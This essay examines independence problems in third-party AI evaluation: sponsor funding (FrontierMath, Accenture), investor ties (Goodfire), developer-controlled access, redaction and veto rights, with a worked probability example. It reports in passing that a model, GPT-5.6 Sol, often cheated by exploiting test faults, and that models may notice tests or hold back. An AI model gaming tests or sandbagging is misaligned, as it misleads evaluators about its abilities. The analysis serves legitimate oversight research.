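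Accenture also has good arguments on its side. Its yearly revenue is about $70 billion, so losing Anthropic would hurt it far less than losing a major client would hurt a small specialist. It would also suffer if Claude failed badly in a client's systems, so it has a reason to look for faults. That reason is weaker than it first appears, because Accenture could protect its clients by telling Anthropic privately, and the public would benefit only if Accenture also published what it found.

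Accenture also has alternatives to Anthropic. It announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the December deal, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). A consultancy that can move clients to a rival's model has less to fear from offending Anthropic. But its partners then have conflicting interests, since a harsh report on Claude could help OpenAI and a mild one could help Anthropic.

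In October, Anthropic published its own test of independence, under which evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The same post listed Accenture as one of Anthropic's evaluators. Accenture may well pass, because a firm of its size does not need Anthropic to survive. But a test of dependence does not cover evaluators that have a lot to lose without being dependent. By the accountants' standard of independence in appearance, a reasonable outsider would have grounds to doubt Accenture's judgement of Claude, even if its staff are honest.

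METR also works inside Anthropic, unpaid, so the public does not have to rely on Accenture alone. If the two examined the same question and disagreed, readers would learn something about both. But METR is much too small to replace the capacity that Anthropic and Accenture plan to build.

### FrontierMath

Besides goodwill, a sponsor can get access to the test itself. In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a *benchmark*, or standard set of test questions, of very difficult mathematics problems. The problems were unpublished, which press coverage said would stop AI companies from training their models on them. Neither the public nor many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems knew that OpenAI was paying for the benchmark and could see most of it.

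Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. Epoch had approached several possible funders before OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had paid for an earlier pilot. OpenAI owned the 300 problems and had the questions and solutions for all but a planned set of 50. It would receive only the questions for those 50, so that Epoch could test models against answers no developer had seen. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the score, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

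The facts came out in stages:

- *November 2024.* Epoch asked OpenAI for permission to disclose its involvement but did not have it in time for the announcement. The first four versions of the FrontierMath paper did not mention OpenAI.
- *20 December 2024.* OpenAI announced a new model, o3, and reported that it had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath. The previous best was 2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch now had permission, and a new version of its paper thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The announcement of the partnership did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them.
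- *January 2025.* A post on the discussion site LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that contributors had been misled. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the company had made a mistake, and Epoch published its fuller account.

More than 60 mathematicians had worked on the problems. They had signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch had told them not to discuss the problems by email or use common online editing tools, to prevent leaks. It had told some of them that an AI company was providing funds, but not which one. Epoch later acknowledged that its contract would have let it tell all of them about the funding without naming the company.

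Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train its models on the problems. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would help, because outsiders could not check it and companies sometimes train on test questions without noticing. Others pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems. A company that can run a good test whenever it likes can try many small changes to a model and keep the ones that raise the score, which a rival can't do if it has to wait for Epoch to test its finished model.

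Some commenters doubted that the arrangement did much harm. One noted that OpenAI already had plenty of hard problems for training. Another thought Epoch had been wrong to hide the deal, but that a good public measure of AI progress was probably worth the help it gave OpenAI. Good tests are also expensive. One commenter estimated from Epoch's job advertisements that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million.

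The secrecy was harder to defend, because some of the mathematicians might have refused to help if they had known who would receive their work. The reaction was harsh, as Meyer (2025) reported for Fortune in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

None of this shows that Epoch inflated o3's score. OpenAI ran the test itself, and Epoch's lead mathematician said in January that Epoch had not yet verified the result. He personally believed the score was genuine but would not vouch for it until Epoch had finished the 50 reserved problems and tested the model on them. Besiroglu's first reply had suggested that this safeguard already existed.

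The case is better evidence about disclosure. OpenAI's contract controlled when the public could learn who had paid, and readers saw a striking score from o3 without knowing that OpenAI owned the test. In the earlier calculation, hiding a sponsor lowers p, the chance of exposure, because outsiders have no reason to look for bias in the sponsor's favour.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. It also contacted the mathematicians individually. These changes dealt with the secrecy, but OpenAI still owned all 300 problems, including the reserved ones.

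Epoch has since taken more work from developers, and it now publishes a list of clients. The list includes OpenAI again in 2026, for an audit of FrontierMath's data and a tool to check answers to open mathematical problems. Google DeepMind and xAI have paid for model evaluations, and Anthropic has paid for a small pilot of a new benchmark. Before accepting a project, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish.

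The list of Epoch's donors and clients would have prevented most of the FrontierMath dispute. But it gives amounts only for donations, not client work, and it may leave out contracts worth less than $30,000. Readers can see that Epoch works for several competing developers, which probably makes it less dependent on any one of them, but they can't tell how much each developer pays.

### Developers that own part of an evaluator

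Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, specialises in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside an AI model as it works. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, is one of Goodfire's investors.

Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* named Anthropic among the investors in the company's April 2025 funding round. This was Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. Goodfire had already received money from a fund that Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, runs with Anthropic, according to Menlo's *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think*.

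Anthropic has conflicting interests in Goodfire's work at OpenAI. It would gain from a report that embarrassed OpenAI, its competitor, but as a Goodfire shareholder it would also gain if Goodfire pleased OpenAI and won more work. It is not obvious which interest would matter more, or whether Goodfire's staff think about either. Anthropic's stake may also be small by now. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* does not name Anthropic among the investors in a later $150 million round, which valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion.

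The investment would be more worrying if Goodfire evaluated Anthropic. A harsh report might then reduce the value of something Anthropic owned, and Anthropic would have influence as a shareholder as well as a client. Anthropic's October test does not clearly address this, because its equity rule covers an evaluator that owns part of a developer, not the reverse.

OpenAI's own dealings with Goodfire may matter more. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that, according to The Information, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners value its independence, or that they expect it to be worth more. Either way, even a small chance of a $5 billion sale would add far more to V in the calculation above than an evaluation fee would.

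Goodfire's role at OpenAI also looks less like auditing than the other assessors' roles do. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the company's models. Mowshowitz wrote that this seemed "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI" but was glad the company was getting the help. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire's conclusions deserve less weight than those of an evaluator whose main job is to inform the public.

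An evaluator can also own shares in companies across the AI industry. Epoch invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor companies as part of a diversified portfolio. It reasons that if AI advances quickly, the shares will rise and it will have more money when its work matters most. This makes sense as insurance, but it means that an organisation that measures AI progress gains financially when investors believe progress is fast. Epoch's holdings would be easier to judge if it named the companies.

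### Donors with stakes in AI companies

Donations can also connect an evaluator to a developer if the donor owns shares in the developer. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first major funding round, announced in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also invested.

Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz all have links to organisations that fund evaluators. Tallinn gave Epoch $600,000 in January 2025 and has been the largest funder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports both Epoch and METR. Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, another donor to both, and personally invested in Goodfire's later funding round. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy.

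Coefficient Giving is by far Epoch's largest donor. Its listed grants since 2022 total about $48 million, including $22.7 million in October 2026, and make up more than nine-tenths of all the donations for which Epoch gives an amount. A donor this large has more power over Epoch's future than any client is likely to have, even if it never uses it.

The link to Anthropic is still weak. A donor would have to care how one report affects the value of their shares, and the evaluator would have to know or guess this and act on it. People who mainly wanted to make money from Anthropic would have little reason to fund groups that look for faults in its models. Donors may also have sold or given away their shares since 2021.

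Donors could just as easily push evaluators the other way, toward finding models dangerous. Many people give to AI safety groups because they think advanced AI is dangerous, and an evaluator that kept reporting that models were safe might worry about seeming unnecessary. So an evaluator that refuses developers' money still has a financial interest in its findings. But replacing one obvious pressure with weaker ones that may partly cancel out is probably an improvement.

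METR's ban on gifts from company employees deals with part of this problem. An engineer at Anthropic can't donate to METR, but the ban as stated would not stop an outside investor who owned a much larger share of the company. Extending the ban to investors would exclude some of the most generous donors in AI safety, and an evaluator that lost them might have to start charging developers. An easier first step would be for evaluators to publish their major donors' investments in the companies they test.

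## Dependence on access granted by the developer

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer's permission to test unreleased closed models, and the developer can usually refuse next time. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped working with METR, donors could keep paying METR's staff, but METR could no longer do much of the work it is best known for. The value of the relationship, V, therefore includes future access even when the evaluator charges nothing.

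Developers need evaluators too, but they can more easily turn down an agreement. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that a developer can refuse an evaluator's terms without consequence, so evaluators have little bargaining power and may have to accept minimal access. A developer can also look for a more agreeable evaluator, while an evaluator that wants to study OpenAI's newest model can get access only from OpenAI.

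### What a developer can grant or withhold

A developer can be generous with one kind of access and sparing with another.

| What the developer controls | How a limit can weaken a finding |
|---|---|
| Model version | The evaluator may test a different version from the one the public gets. |
| Version without safeguards | The model refuses dangerous tasks, so the evaluator can't tell whether it could do them. |
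| Written reasoning | The evaluator misses signs that the model has noticed the test or is holding back. |
| Model internals | The evaluator has to judge the model by its answers alone. |
| Documents and internal results | The evaluator can't check what evidence the developer left out. |
| Staff | Nobody can explain an odd result or correct the official account. |
| Time | The evaluator can't repair faults in its tests or learn how to get the best out of the model. |

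Developers often have good reasons for these limits. A thief who obtained a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could run the model without paying for its development, and details of its design would help competitors. Developers could remove some limits with little downside, though. In February 2025, OpenAI gave METR an earlier version of GPT-4.5 a week before releasing the model. Readers need to know when the tested version differs from the released one, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version an arbitrary identifier. Anyone could then check whether two versions were the same without learning how the model works.

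Access to a model's reasoning matters more as models get better at recognising tests. Apollo Research describes reading the reasoning as a primary way to detect that a model has noticed a test, because models sometimes write that they seem to be in one. Evaluators can read the reasoning only when the developer chooses to show it to them.

Most limits on access make a model look less dangerous than it is. An evaluator who has too little time, or a version that refuses to answer, will probably underestimate what the model can do. A lack of information can also lead an evaluator to overestimate it. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams from code. The drawing is less impressive once one learns that the model's training data may have included many similar drawings of animals.

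Secrecy can also limit who within the evaluator checks its work. METR restricts its most sensitive information about unreleased models, including which developer it is working with, to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames. Companies are more willing to share secrets with an organisation that protects them, but these restrictions leave fewer colleagues able to give the work the impartial review that accountants rely on.

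### From o3 to Claude Mythos 5.2

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 shows how a deadline affects a result. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR was concerned about how little time it had. METR had used only simple *scaffolds*, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, and expected higher scores with more effort. It also warned that testing a model's abilities before release was not enough to manage the risk.

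METR had the same problem in 2024 with an early version of o1. In ten days, it could not fix all the failures caused by the test setup rather than the model, and small changes to the scaffold raised scores substantially. METR could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's capabilities. An evaluator that discloses a short deadline, as METR did with o3, still can't determine what more time would have revealed.

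Access was much better by June 2026, when OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR could read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also answered questions about the model, told METR about incidents inside the company, and supplied a guide to setting up its coding agent, Codex.

METR still could not measure the model properly. It tried to estimate Sol's *time horizon*, the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by exploiting faults in the tests, and the answer depended on how METR counted those attempts:

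| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

METR considered none of these numbers robust. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models partly on the general trend and partly on other test scores OpenAI had shared. METR had good access to the model but still needed OpenAI's own evidence to interpret it.

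METR also counted OpenAI's willingness to share incidents as a positive sign about its safety practices. This is reasonable, because a company that hid its incidents would be more worrying. But an evaluator that depends on access has a reason to praise companies for granting it, so readers should give such praise less weight than a test result.

METR's assessments of Anthropic's models changed in a similar way. For Claude Mythos 5, also in June 2026, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks, but these could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Anthropic provided a little further evidence, which suggested that progress was roughly on trend. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR also had ten business days to use the model with its reasoning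 visible. It based the assessment mainly on Anthropic's information and supplemented this with its own tests.

More access therefore made METR rely more on the developer in one respect. When a model becomes too capable for an evaluator's tests to measure, the evaluator needs other evidence, and most of it belongs to the company. The evaluator can ask probing questions and compare the answers with its own results, but it would struggle to notice if the company had chosen its evidence selectively.

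For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) published observations from September and referred readers to a newer assessment based on much more internal information. That assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), drew on the closer access that Anthropic had begun to grant in October. However, another METR team had just written a "relatively lightweight" review based on a single document. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explained that they had agreed to do the work before the new arrangement and did not have its access. Readers can therefore infer little from METR's name about how much the reviewers saw.

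### How METR made its Frontier Risk Report

The clearest account of how access can shape an evaluation comes from METR itself. Its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined the risks from AI agents that each company was using internally between 16 February and 16 March, instead of testing one model just before release. The work went as follows:

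1. Each company gave METR its most capable internal model or models, with their raw reasoning. It also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly AI was improving.
2. METR tested the models. A progress report by METR mentions six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges. METR also used public sources and the results of a separate project, begun by a member of Anthropic's staff, in which a METR researcher tested the company's monitoring from inside.
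3. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date. It told them that this was a notice and not a request for approval, then made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

No company could veto the public report, and METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements. METR also told its supporters that broad analysis and deep access had let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats that previous projects had needed. The evaluation of Mythos 5 that June was based on much less information, and testing alone could not support such a statement.

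But the companies had another source of power, the *silent exit*. Until a company approved the use of any of its private information, it could leave without the public learning that it had taken part. It could therefore read METR's private report before deciding whether to stay.

Suppose a company objects to an awkward detail in its private report and asks METR to drop it. METR can refuse, but the company may then withdraw from the exercise, and METR would lose access to all its other private information. A sensible evaluator might give up the detail to keep that access. The company doesn't have to threaten to leave, because both sides know it can. Companies with bad results also benefit most from being able to leave, so exercises that let companies withdraw silently may end up covering the better-behaved ones.

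METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected smaller decisions as well as the project's design, including the silent exit. Companies could remove or anonymise their non-public information. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting these redactions and mentioned them only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some redactions removed interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not note their removal.

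METR also held back some unflattering claims that it considered weak and marginal. Leaving out one such claim hardly matters, but many omissions can make a company look better than it should if the evaluator holds criticism to a stricter standard than praise. METR did not describe using such a double standard.

METR's decision to avoid inviting comparisons between companies probably hurt readers more. A government deciding which company to examine first, or an engineer deciding where to work, would want to know which was least careful. METR would have found it harder to keep four competitors in a voluntary project if each had feared coming last. It also had a scientific reason for caution, because companies that share different information are hard to compare fairly.

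METR stood by its claims and conclusions despite this, and nothing in its account suggests they were false. The terms are more likely to have affected what METR left out, and its assurance does not cover omissions. METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies must disclose. A reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needed the relationship more than the company needed the evaluation.

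### Can a guest be a check?

The same imbalance became a public controversy in September 2026, when Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks and named METR as an example. In the newsletter essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it was not. Gyges's most serious objection concerned METR's personal ties to Anthropic, but two others concerned its capacity and authority.

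METR had told the press that it had about 35 employees, and Gyges doubted that more than a few worked directly on evaluations. Anthropic employs thousands of people. Gyges thought METR could not even keep a record of what Anthropic was doing, let alone check it.

A small staff can limit how much of a developer's work an evaluator examines. METR lists 25 technical staff, apart from its leadership, and they also do research and work with other companies. But examiners don't have to match the size of the organisation they examine. They can sample its records and concentrate on the most dangerous activities, and reviewing a developer's test plan takes much less work than rerunning all the tests. The main problem is that a small team needs the developer to tell it where to look, so a shortage of staff makes it more dependent on the developer.

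Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. Bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't opt out of supervision. By contrast, Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave, as METR's staff know. Gyges thought Anthropic could at least have signed a contract giving an auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish.

Now that Anthropic has announced the arrangement, ending it would be harder, because journalists would ask why METR had left and METR might tell them. But Anthropic could reduce METR's access without expelling it, for instance by answering questions more slowly or assigning less knowledgeable staff. An evaluator might put up with this for a long time to avoid losing all access.

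Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. Taken literally, its rule against operational dependence would exclude anyone whose main work is testing unreleased versions of Claude. Anthropic presumably means something narrower, but the rule does not remove the dependence Gyges described.

Gyges's preference for an auditor with legal powers faces a practical objection. Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague for anyone to verify. No settled methods exist for testing them. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then judge it for themselves, and companies would find it harder to get away with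 choosing overly friendly evaluators.

Cotra's proposal would reduce the need to trust an evaluator's judgement, though readers would still have to trust the evaluator not to lie. The proposal would do less about the company's power, because an investigator needs the company's consent both to obtain confidential evidence and to publish it. A legal right of access would help investigators obtain evidence even while the science remained unsettled.

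### Why METR accepts the terms, and what it can do without them

When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, it explained why it works under limited agreements. It thinks companies should be able to share technical details with outsiders without those details spreading further, and that limited agreements let everyone try out methods before setting up a formal oversight relationship. It also told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

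This argument was good when the alternative was no access at all, and the results so far support it. In February 2025, METR received an early version of GPT-4.5 a week before release. By October 2026, a METR team had almost the same access at Anthropic as an employee. METR's patience may have helped, although the summer's security incidents and political pressure probably did too. The argument gets weaker as companies and lawmakers start relying on these pilots as real checks, despite METR's caveats.

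METR did not have to agree to access terms with the developers to test the DeepSeek and Qwen models, because the models can be downloaded. In mid-2025, it evaluated six of them with three sets of tasks and estimated their time horizons. It found that DeepSeek's latest models were about as capable at working autonomously as the leading models of late 2024.

METR had no special access that DeepSeek could withdraw and no relationship with DeepSeek to protect. It compared DeepSeek's models directly with those of competitors. The contrast with the *Frontier Risk Report* is only weak evidence that access influences METR's reporting, because METR puts its partners' models on the same chart. The more important advantage is that others can download the same weights and repeat the test.

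Public weights also allow some kinds of testing that closed models usually don't. An evaluator can look inside the model, train it further to remove its safeguards, and take as long as it likes. However, these evaluations took place after release, too late to affect the decision to publish the weights. METR could measure the models' abilities this way, but it couldn't assess how well DeepSeek controlled its systems, because testing the weights couldn't show how staff used the models, whether the company monitored them, or what had gone wrong during training.

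Most of the strongest models are closed. Anyone can pay to use such a model after its release, but the developer may hide the model's raw reasoning, and its terms of use may forbid certain tests. Evaluators who want to try dangerous requests often need a *safe harbour*, an agreement that the developer will not punish them for doing so. Evaluators are therefore more independent when they test a closed model after its release than before, but the developer still has some control.

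### Keeping the evaluator's work private from the developer

Evaluators usually test closed models through an interface that the developer runs on its own computers, so the developer may be able to see every question and answer. Bucknall and colleagues argue that this makes results harder to trust, even if the evaluator has all the access it wants.

They call the difficulty a *mutual privacy problem* and define it with four sets of information:

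- Pₘ is what the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator.
- Rₑ is what the evaluator needs from the owner.
- Pₑ is what the evaluator wants to keep from the owner.
- Rₘ is what the owner needs from the evaluator.

The problem exists when each side needs information the other wants to protect. For example, an evaluator may need to know how the developer trained a model, but the training method is a trade secret. The developer may want to watch the tests to check that the evaluator stays within the agreed limits, but watching would reveal the test questions.

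As with FrontierMath, a developer could train its models on the evaluator's questions. Questions about cyberattacks or weapons may also be dangerous in themselves. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their most secret set away from the company's servers. Some developers offer not to store what customers send, but it is unclear whether evaluators get this option or could verify that the developer honours it.

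A test can become unreliable simply because the company being tested knows how it works. Volkswagen built cars with software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, the speed and the air pressure, and controlled emissions properly only during the test. Bucknall and colleagues note that an AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when an evaluation is happening and keeps control of the model throughout. They do not accuse any developer of manipulating an evaluation this way.

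Monitoring by the developer could also affect an evaluator that depends on continued access. If the developer can see which lead a tester is following, it can prepare an explanation before the tester finishes, and the tester may hesitate to follow a lead that would annoy the company. Embedded evaluators are probably more exposed than external ones. They get more information, but they use the company's systems and question its staff, so the company can learn a lot about what they suspect.

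Bucknall and colleagues suggest several solutions:

- A neutral intermediary could see the whole process and tell each side only what it needs to know. Both sides would have to trust the intermediary, and developers would have to give up some control.
- Cryptography might one day prove that a developer had not recorded the tests, though the three researchers knew of no work that achieved this.
- Secure areas on computer chips could run a test without revealing the questions to the developer or the weights to the evaluator. An early demonstration worked only for benchmarks and still revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

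Some people want evaluators to be more open with developers. After METR's predecessor tested an Anthropic model, the company said it could have helped the team find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about the team's approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but they would rather give evaluators more information and let them work in private, even if that meant rediscovering things the developer already knew. Others might object that secret methods are hard to check. Bucknall and colleagues respond that an independent body could accredit evaluators. That body would need to see enough of the evaluators' work to judge it.

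## Who controls what is published

An evaluator can have good access and do careful work but still be unable to tell the public what it found. Developers attach publication conditions to the access they grant, and evaluators accept them before they know what they will find. The strictest conditions require the developer's approval for the whole text, while the loosest allow the developer to remove only particular facts.

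A developer that can review an evaluator's draft and remove parts of it could hide a bad result. The evaluator may also write differently because it knows the developer will read the draft. Readers see only the final text, so they need to know what the developer could have removed and whether it removed anything.

### Approval before publication

When METR's predecessor tested GPT-4, it had no right to tell outsiders what it found. By 2025, OpenAI let its testers publish, but only after it had approved the text. OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts in November of that year. One contract let a tester publish research only for non-commercial purposes and barred it from revealing confidential information without permission. The tester needed OpenAI's written approval for every paper, even one with nothing confidential in it.

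The contract defined confidential information to include whatever the tester produced for OpenAI and the outputs of any model version that was not publicly available on the proposed publication date. A tester who found something alarming a week before a release therefore needed OpenAI's consent to warn the public. Evaluators often test early versions that are never released, and the outputs of those versions stayed confidential even after the finished model came out.

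Under the looser terms in another excerpt, researchers could publish non-commercial work on the public version of a model without asking permission, and most secrecy obligations ended after two years, except those covering trade secrets.

OpenAI wrote that it reviews drafts to protect confidential information and check facts. Evaluators can easily make mistakes about a system they have known for only a week or two, so it makes sense to let the company correct them. But a company can point out a mistake without having the power to block the report until the evaluator agrees. A company with that power can treat a dispute about what a result means as a dispute about accuracy, and then settle it without the evaluator's consent.

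OpenAI named METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 as one that it had reviewed in this way. On LessWrong, Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions:

- details and specific wording of an "assurance checklist", presumably statements that METR had asked OpenAI to confirm
- some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on 1 August.

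Sato wrote that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. Sato also thought the review was reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as robust formal oversight. None of the listed redactions appears to hide a conclusion. The reasoning extracts are probably the biggest loss, because someone who doubted METR's interpretation of the model's behaviour could have used them to check it.

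### An unused veto

A veto gives the developer slightly less control than a right of approval, because a developer can withhold approval by doing nothing but has to act to use a veto. On 20 October 2026, METR published a lightweight review of Anthropic's work on misalignment. Anthropic had a veto over the review but did not use it or make any redactions.

An unused veto is weak evidence that vetoes do no harm. When developers can veto reports, only those they chose not to block are published, so readers can't tell from published reports how often developers block them. An evaluator may also have left something out to avoid a veto, leaving the developer nothing to remove.

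Still, Anthropic has tolerated blunt criticism. In May 2026, before Anthropic announced its new terms for embedded evaluators, METR published a review that found Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. The review was embarrassing for Anthropic, but a finding that its model was dangerous would have been more so.

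### Redaction without a veto

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced looser terms for the six METR staff working inside the company, allowing them to publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto. The French journalist Boero (2026) reported this in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, under a headline saying that the company would not be able to silence them. However, Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

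Anthropic said it does not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. METR described a broader right over its November assessment, under which Anthropic could redact "any non-public information". Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, since there would otherwise be little reason to embed one. So how much readers see depends mostly on how much Anthropic chooses to redact.

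METR can tell readers whether Anthropic made redactions and whether any of its own findings depended significantly on the redacted information. This right prevents a company from removing the main evidence for a conclusion without readers knowing.

Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish. The difference matters most for Accenture, because it has so much other business with Anthropic. Readers who doubt Accenture's judgement would want to see more of its evidence than of METR's, but under these terms they will probably see less.

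### OpenAI's terms

A month later, OpenAI announced protocols for its four embedded assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Security researchers have long accepted similar delays. They usually report a software flaw to the maker first and wait for a fix before publishing it.

Transluce described its terms in the most detail. It has editorial control over its report. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also list what further access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its work.

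Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. This restriction is broader than a redaction because it covers every result about those models. If Transluce found that an internal model was deceiving OpenAI's staff, it could publish nothing about it, even if it left out the company's secrets. OpenAI could in effect lift the restriction by releasing the model, but some models are never released.

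Disagreements about redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce can therefore appeal to people who don't run the company day to day, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance.

Apollo Research secured what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, which let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. It considers this agreement an essential part of the pilot.

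These terms fall short of Altman's September promise, and Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz was pleased with OpenAI's choice of partners but noted that the company had presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's promise.

The table runs from the most developer control to the least.

| Arrangement | What the developer can do | What the evaluator can tell readers |
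|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and METR, GPT-5 report, 2025 | Withhold approval or require redactions | Only what OpenAI approves |
| Anthropic and METR, review of 20 October 2026 | Veto the review | Everything, if Anthropic doesn't object |
| OpenAI and Transluce, November 2026 | Request redactions and bar results on internal-only models | Which access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |
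| Anthropic and METR's embedded team, October 2026 | Redact non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |

### How much a softened or missing report matters

An invented example shows how these powers could affect what a reader believes. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 models are risky. An honest evaluator gives a favourable report on 90% of the safe models and 30% of the risky ones, because tests miss some risks.

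Before reading anything, someone should think that a given model has a 20% chance of being risky. After a favourable report, the chance is

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.78

or about 8%. An adverse report raises it to about 64%.

If evaluators soften half of all adverse findings into favourable ones, perhaps because they expect the developer to object, favourable reports cover 130 risky models instead of 60. A favourable report then lowers the chance that a model is risky only to about 15%, but a reader who doesn't know about the softening will still believe it is 8%.

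If instead nobody softens any reports but developers suppress every adverse one, favourable reports remain as trustworthy as before. Readers who know that an evaluation began can infer from a missing report that the result was bad. Their estimate of the risk then rises to about 64%, the same as if they had read the adverse report, so the developer gains nothing by hiding it.

A silent exit changes this because readers don't know whether there was an evaluation. Suppose evaluators test only half of the 1,000 models, chosen without regard to risk. Most models without a report would then be untested, so a missing report raises the estimated risk only from 20% to about 28%.

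| What the reader sees | Safe models | Risky models | Chance that the model is risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable report, honest evaluator | 720 | 60 | 8% |
| Favourable report, half of adverse findings softened | 760 | 130 | 15% |
| No report, but readers know an evaluation began | 80 | 140 | 64% |
| No report, and half of models go untested | 440 | 170 | 28% |

Even if real readers knew an evaluation had begun, they couldn't be so sure what silence meant, because reports are also delayed for ordinary reasons. But the example suggests that announcing an evaluation before it starts is an easy and effective safeguard. Transluce announced its OpenAI pilot in mid-November, before the work was due to begin in December, so people would ask why if its six weeks at OpenAI ended without a report. Anthropic announced METR's embedded access only after it had started.

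The example also suggests that a veto may do more damage as a threat than when a developer uses it. If an evaluator tones down a finding so that the company will allow the rest to be published, everyone involved may regard this as a sensible compromise. Readers will then trust the report too much, because it looks like any other favourable report. If the company had suppressed the report, people might have noticed that it was missing.

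Redactions cause a different problem, because the developer may remove evidence that readers could use to settle disagreements about the risk. The calculation assumes that readers know how reliable the evaluator is, but in practice they have to guess. After a favourable report, a reader who trusts the evaluator completely may put the risk at 8%, while another who suspects it softened its findings may put it at 15%.

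### The November 2026 assessment

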